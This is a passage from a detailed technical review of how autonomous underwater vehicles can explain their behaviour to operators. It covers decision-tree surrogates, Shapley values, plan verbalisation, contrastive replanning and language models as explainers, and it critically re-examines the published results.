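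A safer approach may be to let operators open details when they want them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment on explanations of AI training data. People who could reveal detailed information step by step took in much more than those who received summaries, but reported a similar mental load. Giving people all the detail at once did not consistently make them better at critiquing the data. People found summaries comfortable, but the researchers warn that this does not make summaries adequate.

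MIRIAM already lets the operator follow "Why is it spiralling up?" with "Why is it doing a GPS fix?" A first answer might be "It is doing a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, both with medium confidence. There is no recent thruster report, so a fault is possible." The system could then explain the purpose of the fix and the depth limit if the operator asks a second question.

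## Learning a simpler model of the vehicle's choices

An expert's tree of reasons goes out of date when the autonomy software changes. In 2022, Gavriilidis and colleagues proposed learning the tree from the software's decisions instead. Their program repeatedly records the vehicle's state and the behaviour the software selected, then trains a simpler model to predict the behaviour from the state. The simpler model is called a surrogate model, and using a decision tree as the surrogate is called decision-tree distillation.

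Like the speak-aloud method, this one does not require the software's code. After an update, developers can run new simulated missions and retrain the surrogate, although they still need an expert's help to choose which parts of the vehicle's state to record.

### From vehicle messages to a sentence

The version that Gavriilidis and colleagues tested in 2023 works in six steps:

1. A listener program collects messages from eight channels of ROS, the software that programs on the vehicle use to exchange data, and reduces them to five features.
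2. The listener pairs each set of features with the behaviour active at that moment.
3. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree from these pairs. It finds the question about a single feature that best separates the behaviours, splits the data by the answers, and repeats the process within each part.
4. During a mission, the tree predicts the behaviour from the current features, and the explainer works out which features led to the prediction.
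5. The explainer stores the vehicle, the behaviour, its cause and the time.
6. A rule-based generator turns this entry into a sentence, such as "USV Philos is now transiting with a different trajectory to avoid an obstacle." (A USV is an uncrewed surface vehicle.)

The names of the five features suggest these meanings:

| Feature | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| ready_plan | Whether the vehicle has a plan ready |
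| current_objective | The objective it is working on, such as launch or a survey |
| progress_type | A code for the stage it has reached |
| same_objective | Whether the objective is the same as before |
| obstacle_found | Whether the vehicles have found an obstacle |

The six behaviours are wait, transit, survey, hold position, replanned transit and avoid obstacle. This model could not explain why an AUV is climbing, because its behaviours do not include GPS fixes and its features do not include depth or battery level. The 2022 design included a GPS behaviour and the battery.

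The five features would be small enough to send over an acoustic link. With a hypothetical limit of 15 objectives and seven progress codes, the features would take 13 bits in the coding scheme Schneider and Schmidt used for status messages. The surrogate could then run ashore, as in the 2022 plan.

### Answering why, why replan and what if

Suppose the tree contains these four rules, which are much simpler than the real ones:

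- If no plan is ready, wait.
- If a plan is ready and there is an obstacle, avoid it.
- If a plan is ready, there is no obstacle and the vehicle has not reached its objective, transit.
- If a plan is ready, there is no obstacle and the vehicle has reached a survey area, survey.

An explainer could use them to answer three kinds of question:

| Question | How the explainer uses the tree | Answer |
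|---|---|---|
| Why did it change course? | It follows the rules that match the current features | It found an obstacle |
| Why did it need to replan? | It compares the features before and after the change | An obstacle appeared during the transit |
| What if there were no obstacle? | It changes that feature and runs the tree again | It would continue its transit |

Gavriilidis and colleagues designed their framework for all three kinds of question, but none of their four published examples answers a what-if question. Answers to what-if questions need particular care because changing one feature can create a situation that could never occur. For instance, someone might change the objective from a survey to recovery but leave the progress code at a value that only surveys use, and the tree would still return a behaviour. Love and colleagues warn that surrogates can produce such infeasible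 scenarios when they do not model how the features affect one another.

### Accuracy in simulation

The training data came from ten simulated missions on the Charles River in Boston. One vehicle carried out the objectives while another looked for obstacles and reported them. The missions lasted 22.5 minutes on average and produced 5,056 instances, or about one every 2.7 seconds. Gavriilidis and colleagues used them to compare five types of model:

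| Model | Accuracy | Average recall | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 89.8% | 85.0% | 25 s |
| Naive Bayes | 82.5% | 86.2% | 0.1 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 66.6% | 82.9% | 5 s |
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 83.8% | 15 s |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 85.0% | 148 s |

They chose the decision tree because people can read its rules and it was about as accurate as the neural network. They limited the tree to 15 end points, each reached by at most eight questions.

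The neural network probably did no better because all the models had the same five features to work with. When two instances have identical features but different behaviours, any model will get at least one of them wrong. The highest accuracy that any model can reach on a set of data is:

highest accuracy = (1/N) × Σₓ max_b n(x, b)

*N* is the number of instances, and *n*(*x*, *b*) is the number with feature combination *x* and behaviour *b*. If one combination occurs 80 times during transits and 20 times during surveys, no model can get more than 80 of those 100 right from the features alone. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that more training data would raise the accuracy. They also suspect that the features leave out an internal state of the software. If so, adding that state would help more than adding missions.

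Recall is the share of a behaviour's instances that the model identifies correctly. The tree's average recall of 85.0% is lower than its accuracy. It is probably an unweighted average, because weighting each behaviour by how common it is would make the two figures equal. If so, the tree tended to do worse on the less common behaviours.

### The Charles River trial

The tree was 99% accurate on 1,331 instances from a trial on the river itself with two surface vehicles, Heron and Philos. The 2022 plan had included an underwater vehicle, but the 2023 paper reports results only for these two, so the trial did not test the method on an AUV or over an acoustic link. The researchers evaluated the explanations only informally and left a formal user study for later.

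The trial on real vehicles was an easier test than the simulation, so the rise from 90% to 99% does not mean that the surrogate worked better there. The trial did not include the hold-position behaviour, which the tree had confused with several others in simulation. SRPe's *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*, a project page from the Scottish Research Partnership in Engineering, also notes that the trial used only some of the simulated objectives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tree is right 55% of the time when the vehicle is holding position and 99% of the time otherwise, and that holding position makes up a fifth of the simulated data. Its accuracy in simulation is then about 90%, and leaving out that behaviour raises it to 99% without any change to the tree.

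High accuracy can also hide failures on rare behaviours. If obstacle avoidance made up 1% of the instances, a model that never recognised it could still score 99%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating accuracy separately for each class when the data are unbalanced. In the river trial, the tree's only errors were mixing up survey and transit, so it correctly identified every instance of obstacle avoidance. However, those instances may have come from only a few encounters. At the simulation's sampling rate, a single 40-second manoeuvre would produce 15 instances.

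The timing of the errors matters more to an operator than their number. An error rate of 1% is about 13 instances, which Gavriilidis and colleagues attribute to the progress feature because it did not fully indicate when the vehicle switched between transit and survey. If each error came just after a different switch, the tree would have been wrong at 13 of the moments when an operator was most likely to ask for an explanation. A more useful test would measure accuracy in the first few seconds after each switch.

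Work on another surface vessel shows how much the choice of data matters. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) trained a tree to imitate a neural network that docks a simulated ship. They found that getting a balanced set of data was the hardest part, so they let the tree steer the ship, collected data from the failed attempts, and trained it again. The final tree had 681 end points and failed about 3% more often than the network. The two differed most on attempts where the network itself failed, which most need explaining.

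Gjærum and colleagues suggest using such a difference to alert a supervisor. An AUV explainer could similarly compare the surrogate's prediction with the behaviour in the latest status message. If they differed, it could report the actual behaviour without giving a reason.

### Shapley values

The path through a tree shows which features the tree checked, but not how much each one affected the prediction. Gavriilidis and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the features. They did this partly to prepare for future surrogates, such as neural networks, that have no readable path. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

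φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any subset that leaves out feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* also becomes known. The first bracket weights that change so that every order of revealing the features counts equally.

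Suppose a model uses two features to predict the probability that a vehicle will avoid an obstacle. These figures are invented:

| What is known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| The objective is a survey | 20% |
| There is an obstacle | 70% |
| Both | 90% |

Learning about the obstacle raises the output by 60 points if it comes first and by 70 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 65 points. For the objective, the increases are 10 and 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 80 points, the difference between the final output of 90% and the baseline of 10%. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) notes that Shapley values always add up in this way.

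This property makes it possible to check the values that Gavriilidis and colleagues published for four moments in one mission. The table assumes that they printed the values in the same order as their list of features:

| What the vehicle was doing | Predicted behaviour | Value for the objective | Value for the obstacle | Sum of all five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the launch point | Transit | −0.328 | 0.034 | −0.335 |
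| Avoiding an obstacle | Avoid obstacle | −0.282 | −0.061 | −0.335 |
| Surveying | Transit (wrong) | −0.328 | 0.034 | −0.335 |
| Surveying, later on | Survey | −0.160 | 0.017 | −0.334 |

All four sums are negative, and those for transit and obstacle avoidance agree to seven decimal places. The negative sums are surprising because the probability of the behaviour the tree predicts should usually be above its average, which would make the sum positive. Most likely, all four sets of values describe one behaviour that the tree did not predict, and its probability fell each time from an average of about 33% to almost zero. It would have to be wait, hold position or replanned transit, because the tree predicted each of the other three behaviours at least once. If so, the values show why the tree ruled that behaviour out, but not why it predicted transit or obstacle avoidance.

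The values also do not match the sentence that gives the obstacle as the reason, because the objective's value is more than four times as large as the obstacle's. The obstacle is a sensible reason, but the generator cannot have found it just by choosing the feature with the largest value.

Even correctly calculated Shapley values can mislead. Gavriilidis and colleagues describe the method as reliable, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) construct models in which irrelevant features get credit and relevant ones get none. The same thing can happen with two yes-or-no features. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of replanning (again invented), and that all four combinations are equally common:

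| | Objective unchanged | Objective changed |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0% | 100% |
| Obstacle | 75% | 75% |

A vehicle might meet an obstacle just as its objective changes. The output is 75%, and it would be the same if the objective had not changed. But the average output is 62.5% with neither feature known, 75% with only the obstacle known, and 87.5% with only the change of objective known. The obstacle's Shapley value is the average of +12.5 and −12.5 points, which is zero, while the change of objective gets 12.5 points. An explainer that relied on these values would wrongly give the operator the change of objective as the reason.

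Another problem, according to Gjærum and colleagues, is that the usual way of calculating these values assumes that the features are independent. An AUV's current objective and its progress towards it are clearly not independent.

### A survey explained as a transit

The explanation for the third moment in the mission was false. The vehicle had begun its survey, but the progress feature was 1, and the tree predicted a transit. The generator then wrote that Philos was "moving towards the objective area to perform a survey". Later in the survey, the progress feature had a different value, and the explanation was correct.

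| Stage | Value of progress_type | Actual behaviour | Behaviour in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey begun | 1 | Survey | Transit |
| Later in the survey | A value unique to surveys | Survey | Survey |

The sentence is plausible, so an operator would have no reason to doubt it. The Shapley values would not reveal the error, because they are identical to those for the correct explanation at the launch point. The tree could not distinguish a vehicle approaching the area from one that had just begun work there, because it had no feature that recorded whether the survey had started. An operator who believed this explanation might think the first survey line was missing from the data.

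A feature missing from the surrogate could do the same harm as a cause missing from an expert's tree. If the surrogate has no feature for thruster faults, for example, it will attribute an AUV's climb to something else when a failing thruster caused it. The simulations might not reveal the problem, because a surrogate trained on missions without faults can predict every behaviour in those missions correctly.

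Five features can leave out much of how the software on the river vehicles makes decisions. In *Coordinating Multiple Autonomies to Improve Mission Performance*, Cesar, DeFilippo and colleagues describe how Philos combined SeeByte's Neptune with MOOS-IvP, autonomy software from MIT, in tests on the same river in July 2021. Neptune plans a route around known obstacles and sends it to MOOS-IvP, which steers the vehicle. MOOS-IvP avoids an obstacle by itself if the obstacle is missing from Neptune's data, if the change of route would be too small to justify replanning, or if Neptune has no time to replan.

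Neptune also sends a new route when a moving obstacle clears the way to a much shorter path. A feature that records only whether there is an obstacle can't show that the vehicle changed course because one left. If another obstacle is still nearby, the surrogate's explanation might even be that the vehicle turned to avoid it.

### Testing whether the reason is the real one

Like an expert's tree, a surrogate can predict the vehicle's behaviour correctly but for the wrong reason. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal explanation in robotics, distinguishes questions about association, such as how seeing one thing changes a belief about another, from questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The surrogate learns only associations, so its explanations may cite a variable that is merely correlated with the true cause, as Love and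 colleagues warn.

*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) also distils an agent's choices into a decision tree. It describes the path through the tree as rules that the agent "may" have used, because the tree only approximates the agent's reasoning, whereas "To avoid an obstacle" gives a reason without that warning.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogate models could closely match a neural network's predictions and still lose what made the network better than simpler models. A surrogate that predicts 99% of an AUV's decisions correctly could still be wrong about the unusual ones that the operator most needs to understand.

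An intervention is a better test. Love and colleagues define it as forcing a variable to take a certain value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and then working out the effects. Suppose that in every training mission, an obstacle appeared just as the vehicle reached the end of a survey line. The tree could use either event to predict the turn that followed. To find out which one caused the turn, developers could rerun the mission in a simulator and change one event at a time:

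| Change | Result if the obstacle caused the turn | Result if the end of the line caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the obstacle | No turn | The vehicle turns |
| Keep the obstacle but extend the line | The vehicle turns | No turn |

The developers should first rerun the mission unchanged to check that the vehicle turns at the same point. They also need to allow for backup causes. If two obstacles block the route, the vehicle will turn even if one is removed, so they have to remove both.

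The developers must run this test on the autonomy software itself, because rerunning the surrogate with a changed feature shows only what the surrogate would do. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the same principle to machine-learning models. It accepts a claim that a change would alter a decision only after running the original model on the changed input. Such tests answer narrow questions, so the paper uses other methods to suggest possible reasons and then checks them against the model.

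A surrogate could likewise suggest reasons for an AUV's choices, which developers would then check in a simulator. Gavriilidis and colleagues did not run such a test, but their tree is small enough to make one practical. It has 15 end points, each reached through at most eight questions, so there are at most 120 conditions to check. Developers could run the test after each software update and remove any failed reasons before operators saw them.

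## Explaining a plan and comparing it with alternatives

A surrogate model predicts one behaviour at a time from the vehicle's current state. Some autonomy software also plans ahead, so the reason for one step may lie several steps later. For example, a vehicle might move away from a valve it has to turn because it must first surface for a repair. Planning software contains an explicit model of what each action requires and changes, and an explainer can use that model directly instead of imitating the software's choices.

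### How automated planning works

An automated planner starts from a description of the current situation (the initial state), a set of goals and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the vehicle can perform it, and effects, which it makes true. A program called a solver searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies every goal.

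*A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) defines classical planning as planning with a model that contains only facts that are true or false. Numeric planning adds quantities such as fuel, and temporal planning adds actions that take time. AUV missions need both because the battery is limited and some actions last much longer than others.

In 2021, Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, introduced a planning model for AUV inspections. It has eight actions: moving between points, mapping a structure, inspecting a rock, turning a valve, communicating, recharging, repairing hardware and returning to a safe position for recovery. Three of them look like this in simplified form:

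| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | The vehicle is at A, and A connects to B | The vehicle is at B |
| Repair hardware | The vehicle is at a surface point | The hardware is stable |
| Turn a valve | The vehicle is at the valve and has an arm, and the hardware is stable | The valve is in its new position |

For a small example mission, a solver called OPTIC produced a plan of 16 actions. This version combines the seven mapping actions into one row and rounds the times:

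| Start | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Move from point 0 to point 10 | 10 s |
| 10 s | Map the structure, starting and ending at point 10 | 52.5 s |
| 62.5 s | Move from point 10 to point 0 | 10 s |
| 72.5 s | Move from point 0 to point 27 | 5 s |
| 77.5 s | Move from point 27 to point 26 | 3 s |
| 80.5 s | Inspect the rock at point 26 | 4 s |
| 84.5 s | Move from point 26 to point 25 | 3 s |
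| 87.5 s | Turn the valve at point 25 | 5 s |
| 92.5 s | Move from point 25 to point 20 | 2 s |
| 94.5 s | End the mission at point 20, the recovery point | 1 s |

### Describing the mission as it runs

Gavriilidis and colleagues wrote the model in PDDL, and operators who do not know that language would struggle to read the solver's output. The researchers therefore built a plan verbaliser, a program that uses templates to describe the plan in English. Before the mission, it describes the initial state, the goals and the steps. During the mission, it produces one message when an action starts and another when it ends. For the first action, the start message is "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10", followed by the start time and duration, and the end message is "Auv is now located at wp10."

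A separate component watches for faults. When it detects one, it gives the verbaliser the type of fault, a risk level and any details, and the planner makes a new plan. In the published example, the vehicle loses track of its position while mapping and later develops a leak:

| Event | Message |
|---|---|
| The software stops the mapping | Mapping was cancelled. |
| It reports the cause | A localisation error has been detected with standard risk. |
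| A recovery plan starts | AUV is re-localising. |
| The vehicle leaks on its way to point 27 | A water leak issue has been detected with high risk level. |
| The planner starts work | Alternative plan is being devised. |
| The new plan starts | AUV is moving from current point to surface. |
| The repair ends | AUV has been repaired. |

The operator learns why each plan changed, but not what will happen to the remaining tasks. Comparing the plans from before and after the leak would show this. The new plan adds three steps (surfacing, communicating and the repair) and keeps the rock inspection and the valve task. A program could make this comparison and write: "The vehicle will surface for a repair, then inspect the rock and turn the valve as planned."

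The evaluation consists of this worked example. Gavriilidis and colleagues also put the system on a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot, and ran the mapping steps on a structure at Heriot-Watt, without the rock and valve tasks. They report no test with operators and write that they need further evaluation to judge how well the explanations clarify the planner's decisions. The verbaliser cannot take questions, and they left that ability for future work.

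The paper does not test an acoustic link, but the vehicle could use one to send short codes instead of sentences, as it could when giving its reasons. If the operator's computer already has the 16-action plan, an action's number and status take seven bits. Sending a plan made under water would take more, about 90 bits for the ten-action plan that follows the leak if there are 30 possible destinations. Until the new plan arrived, the operator's computer would look up the action numbers in the old one and describe the wrong actions, so each message should also identify the plan it belongs to.

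### From description to justification

"AUV is moving from current point to surface" describes a step without justifying it. An explainer can justify the step by tracing what later steps need. The vehicle surfaces because it can only be repaired there. The repair makes the hardware stable, which is a precondition for turning the valve, and turning the valve is one of the mission's goals.

In each link of this chain, an effect of one step is a precondition of a later step, and nothing in between undoes it. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues build explanations from causal links like these and from links of time and hierarchy, such as a step's place within a larger task.

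A chain of links shows that a step serves a purpose, but another step might have served it better. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explaining how a plan works from explaining why it is good. Showing that a plan is good requires comparing it with other plans.

### Asking for a different plan

Krarup and colleagues let the user choose the comparison. Their method has five stages:

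1. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another.
2. The system turns the user's alternative into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model.
4. The solver looks for a plan that satisfies the constraint as well as the original goals.
5. The system shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.

The user can then accept either plan or ask another question, which may add a second constraint to the first. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends this method to models with quantities that change continuously, such as an AUV's battery charge, and also lets users combine questions.

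To require an action, the system gives it an extra effect that records that the action has taken place, then makes that record a goal. In one example, two warehouse robots move two pallets in 20.0 time units, and a user asks why the robot Tom does not load the second pallet. When the plan must include that action, the best one the solver found takes 23.5 units, so the answer is that having Tom load the second pallet would take longer.

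A solver can also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. When the user asks why Tom does not set up a particular shelf, the new plan has Tom set it up and then carry on as before without using it. An AUV operator who asks why the vehicle never communicates during a mission might get a plan in which it communicates just before recovery. Asking why it does not communicate before it starts work on the valve would produce a more useful comparison.

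To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of a river crossing, a delivery problem and a robot arranging objects. The participants wrote 168 questions:

| Form of question | Possible AUV example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Why do A rather than not do it? | Why return to point 0? | 75 |
| Why do A rather than B? | Why inspect the rock now rather than turn the valve? | 35 |
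| Why not do A? | Why not recharge? | 17 |
| Why do A at this time? | Why not turn the valve in the first minute? | 14 |
| Why do A before B? | Why map the structure before turning the valve? | 10 |
| Other | What does this symbol mean? | 17 |

The method covers all but the last row, or 90% of the questions. In the household-robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, by contrast, people rated why-questions as relatively unimportant. The results may differ because Krarup and colleagues had explained the rules of each problem in detail and, for two of the three animations, told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan. People who do not yet understand a system may have other questions. According to Krarup and colleagues, when engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mainly about the model and only later about particular decisions. *Causal-based approaches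 to explain and learn from self-extension* calls these global and local questions. An operator who is new to a planner will probably need answers to global questions first, and replanning does not supply them directly.

### A worked case: turning the valve first

If turning the valve is the most important task in the inspection mission, the operator might ask, "Why map the structure before turning the valve, rather than after?" One way to add the constraint that the valve is turned first is to make its new position a precondition of every mapping action.

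The published plan gives travel times only for the journeys it uses. Assume that each journey takes the same time in reverse and that no other points connect. The points then lie on a line:

point 10 –(10 s)– point 0 –(5 s)– point 27 –(3 s)– point 26 –(3 s)– point 25 –(2 s)– point 20

The vehicle starts at point 0. To turn the valve first, it has to travel right to point 25, left to the structure at point 10, then right again to the recovery point. We also assume that it uses 0.7% of its battery per second and that mission-ending faults occur at a constant rate of 0.1% per second. The chance of such a fault within *t* seconds is then 1 − e^(−0.001*t*).

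| | Published plan | Valve first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent travelling | 33 s | 55 s |
| Valve turned after | 92.5 s | 20 s |
| Mission finished after | 95.5 s | 117.5 s |
| Battery left | 33% | 18% |
| Chance that a fault prevents the valve task | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Chance that a fault cuts the mission short | 9.1% | 11.1% |

If the solver minimizes only mission time, the explanation for the published order is that the alternative takes 22 seconds longer. That is correct, but it omits what this operator cares about most, which is that turning the valve first reduces the risk of missing that task by more than three quarters. Turning the valve first also makes an incomplete mission slightly more likely and leaves less battery. If the operator requires a 20% battery reserve, the alternative is not feasible without recharging.

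The system should therefore compare the plans on every measure that might matter to the operator. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) works towards this by defining a formal vocabulary for the characteristics of plans and the relations between them. A program can use this vocabulary to describe how two plans differ, but it can only compare characteristics that someone has included. The inspection model includes distances and battery levels, but its published description gives no probability of a fault.

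Sometimes there is no reason to give for a choice in a plan. In the valve-first plan, the vehicle passes the rock three times, and inspecting it on any pass gives the same total time. If the operator asks why the inspection is on the first pass, the answer is that the solver happened to find that plan and the others are just as fast.

### Did users find the comparisons helpful?

Krarup and colleagues tested the comparisons on 20 volunteers, including students, engineers and software developers. All could question the warehouse plan and see the resulting alternatives. For half, the system also highlighted the differences and costs. That group asked more questions (an average of 5.1, compared with 3.7) and was more satisfied (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3).

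The reported p-value for satisfaction, about 0.0000001, is too small for a comparison of 20 people. The reported *t* value of 5.57 should give about 0.00003. The researchers probably treated each person's answers to several questions as independent. The difference could still be real, but the study measured satisfaction and did not test whether people understood the plan. Because both groups could ask for alternatives, the result supports highlighting differences but not contrastive replanning itself. Some participants wanted the logic behind each decision, and one wanted the explanation as a sentence. The verbaliser's templates could provide sentences, but explaining the logic would require causal links.

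### Solver time and better plans

Every question requires a new search, which may take longer than the original one. Krarup and colleagues measured the difference using 840 randomly generated questions about stacking crates, running lifts and scheduling a space-station crew. For each problem, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds. These medians exclude 86 questions for which the solver found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one problem.

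The omission matters most for the hardest problem, which originally took 245 seconds to solve. The median planning time for questions about it was about a minute shorter, but 29 of the 70 questions produced no plan within six minutes.

Questions that removed an action from the plan failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. They correspond to "Why do A rather than not do it?", the form people had used most. Weighting each question type's failure rate by how often the 15 participants asked it raises the overall rate from 10% to about 15%.

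Follow-up questions caused fewer difficulties than might be expected. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a series of questions by adding up to 12 constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems, with five minutes for each search. The solver found plans for 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints in place, but had failed on three by the fifth question. A single difficult constraint usually caused more trouble than the number of constraints.

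When a search runs out of time, a plan may still exist, so "I found no plan within three minutes" is a correct answer, but "the vehicle cannot do that" may be false. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes a way to ask questions about all the possible plans for a problem, such as whether any of them includes a given action. If every plan included surfacing, the operator could stop looking for a way to avoid it. The accompanying tool handles classical planning, so it could not account for an AUV's battery or how long its actions take.

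Solvers can also miss good plans. Some of the random questions led to plans that were better than the original, including one that was a third shorter. If an operator's alternative is better, the explainer should report this and offer the alternative, because justifying the original would be misleading. Questioning plans before launch can therefore help operators improve them as well as understand them.

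Before launch, the solver can run on the operator's computer, and a three-minute wait does little harm. During a mission, an AUV moving at 2.5 knots travels about 230 metres in that time. A solver on shore also needs the vehicle's current state. If the message about a leak has not arrived, the solver may return an alternative plan that goes straight to the valve, which the vehicle's own planner has already ruled out.

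### When the operator and the planner disagree about the facts

Replanning is less helpful when the operator is mistaken about what is possible. In the published plan, the vehicle returns from point 10 to point 0 before going to point 27. An operator who believes there is an eight-second direct route from point 10 to point 27 will think the plan wastes seven seconds. If the operator asks for a plan without the return to point 0, and the points connect only as assumed above, the system will find no plan, without showing the operator what they have misunderstood.

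Model reconciliation looks for the misunderstanding. It treats the operator's beliefs as a second planning model and searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make the planner's choice the best one in that model too. If *M* is the operator's model, *E* a set of corrections and π the plan, the task is to find the smallest *E* for which:

cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

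Here one correction is enough: "Points 10 and 27 do not connect." The explainer can leave out the other connections, because the operator is either right about them or does not need them to understand this plan.

To find the correction, the system needs information about what the operator believes. Krarup and colleagues describe two versions of the method, one that assumes the operator's model is known and one that uses a set of possible models. Both apply only to optimal plans for classical problems. In Krarup and colleagues' own approach, the system doesn't guess at the operator's beliefs, and the operator works out the misunderstanding by comparing plans.

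When the operator's model differs from the planner's, either could be wrong. The operator may know from last week's survey that the passage between points 10 and 27 is clear. In that case the planner's model needs correcting, and an explainer that only corrects the operator would justify a worse plan. A better message would be "The planner has no direct route from point 10 to point 27. Should it have one?"

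### Planning in the operator's terms

An explainer can only make such corrections if the operator can see and change the information given to the planner. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes ongoing work on a tool for both specifying an AUV mission and questioning the plan. An interface called a task-bot helps the operator build the model of the mission. Once the solver has produced a plan, the tool explains it and helps the operator explore alternatives. Combining these functions makes sense because a strange plan is often the first sign of a mistake in the specification, such as a missing goal. The paper illustrates the tool with an example walkthrough, which shows how the parts fit together but not how well operators can use them.

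The operator and the planner also need common terms. Krarup and colleagues' method requires users to phrase questions using the actions and objects in the planner's model. An operator may think of "the north side of the structure", while the inspection model contains only points 10 to 16. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) calls this a vocabulary mismatch and argues that explanations have to use terms the user understands.

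*Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) addresses the problem for underwater vehicles. It starts from the premise that the planner's representation often lacks concepts people find useful for discussing a mission. The researchers focused on concepts of space and time, and defined extensions that automatically add them to the planning model.

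As an invented example, suppose that points 10 to 13 are on the north side of the structure. With an extension of this kind, the system could add a fact called "north side mapped" that becomes true once the vehicle has finished mapping between those points. The operator could then ask, "Why not finish the north side before inspecting the rock?" The system could turn the question into a constraint and use the same phrase in its answer. Without the extension, the operator would have to ask about three mapping actions separately.

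The researchers then ran a qualitative study with users in underwater scenarios. It indicated that the new concepts could appear in both users' questions and the system's answers. The concepts helped users convey what they wanted from the mission and let the system include more relevant information in its explanations. This supports adding operators' concepts to the model, but a qualitative study cannot measure how much the additions improve understanding or the resulting missions.

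### Reasons that hold only inside the model

A precondition or cost taken from the planner's own model has an advantage as an explanation over an expert's guess or a surrogate model's Shapley values, because the solver actually used it. This advantage doesn't apply to a plan that a language model wrote without a solver. An explanation that accurately reflects the planner's model can still be wrong about actual conditions at sea.

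For example, in the model, the leaking vehicle can repair itself at any suitable surface point, after which its hardware is stable and the mission continues. The explanation "It is surfacing for a repair, and will then turn the valve" follows correctly from this. In practice, someone would probably have to reach the vehicle, lift it out of the water and find the leak. If the support ship is an hour away, the explanation misleads the operator about what will happen next.

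Simplifications like this are partly deliberate. *Situation-Aware Task Planning for Robust AUV Explorations in Extreme Environments* notes that a planning model has to be abstract for a solver to handle it, so such models often omit properties that affect the vehicle's survival and the quality of the mission. Adding every current, leak and ship movement would make the model more realistic, but might make the solver too slow to answer any question.

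The same simplifications make comparisons between plans less reliable, especially when the plans take nearly the same time. If an alternative is 2% slower in the model, but journeys regularly take 20% more or less time than predicted, the difference is no reason to prefer the original. Developers could estimate the usual error from the logs of earlier missions and have the explainer report such plans as equally fast. The conclusion about the valve-first plan is more secure. If all journeys took 40% longer, that plan would be 31 seconds slower than the published plan instead of 22, and it would still turn the valve more than a minute earlier.

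## Language models as explainers

Besides finding the right reason, an explainer has to interpret the operator's question and put the reason into words. MIRIAM uses hand-written rules and templates for these two tasks. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can do them without such rules or templates. It can also choose the reason, but this is riskier because it can write a convincing reason for a climb even when the mission data contain none.

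### What a language model can replace

| Job | In MIRIAM | With a language model | What must still come from mission data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Rules match the wording | The model turns any wording into a standard request | The names of the mission's vehicles and objectives |
| Choosing the content | Software looks up a value or searches the expert's tree | The model picks facts and reasons from the data in its prompt | The vehicle's state, its behaviour, what triggered it, and the time of each report |
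| Wording the answer | A template | The model writes the sentence | Every number, name and cause in the sentence |

Understanding questions is the most promising of the three. MIRIAM failed on about 14% of correctly spelled questions within its domain because its rules did not cover the wording. A language model could turn "Has it been up for satellites yet?" into the same request as "Has the vehicle taken a GPS fix?" Ordinary software can then check that the request is valid before looking anything up.

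Love and colleagues found that language models were much worse at choosing what to include in an explanation than the team's own software, which searches a robot's behaviour tree for the causes of its decisions. They gave two models everything the software uses, including the tree, a description of how the variables affect one another, and the full log. In a simulated memory exercise, they changed one characteristic of the user, such as attention, and asked why the robot then acted differently. A correct answer had to include that characteristic.

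| Method | Included the right cause | Answers that cited a nonexistent variable | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | None | 0.5 s |
| phi4, asked for one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, asked for several | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, asked for one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, asked for several | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

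Some of the invented variables resembled real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the data. Both models are small enough to run on one computer, and each did the whole task from a single prompt, so using a stronger model or dividing the task better would probably narrow the gap. Love and colleagues expect some invented variables even then. They suggest leaving the search for causes to software and using language models to interpret questions and word the answers.

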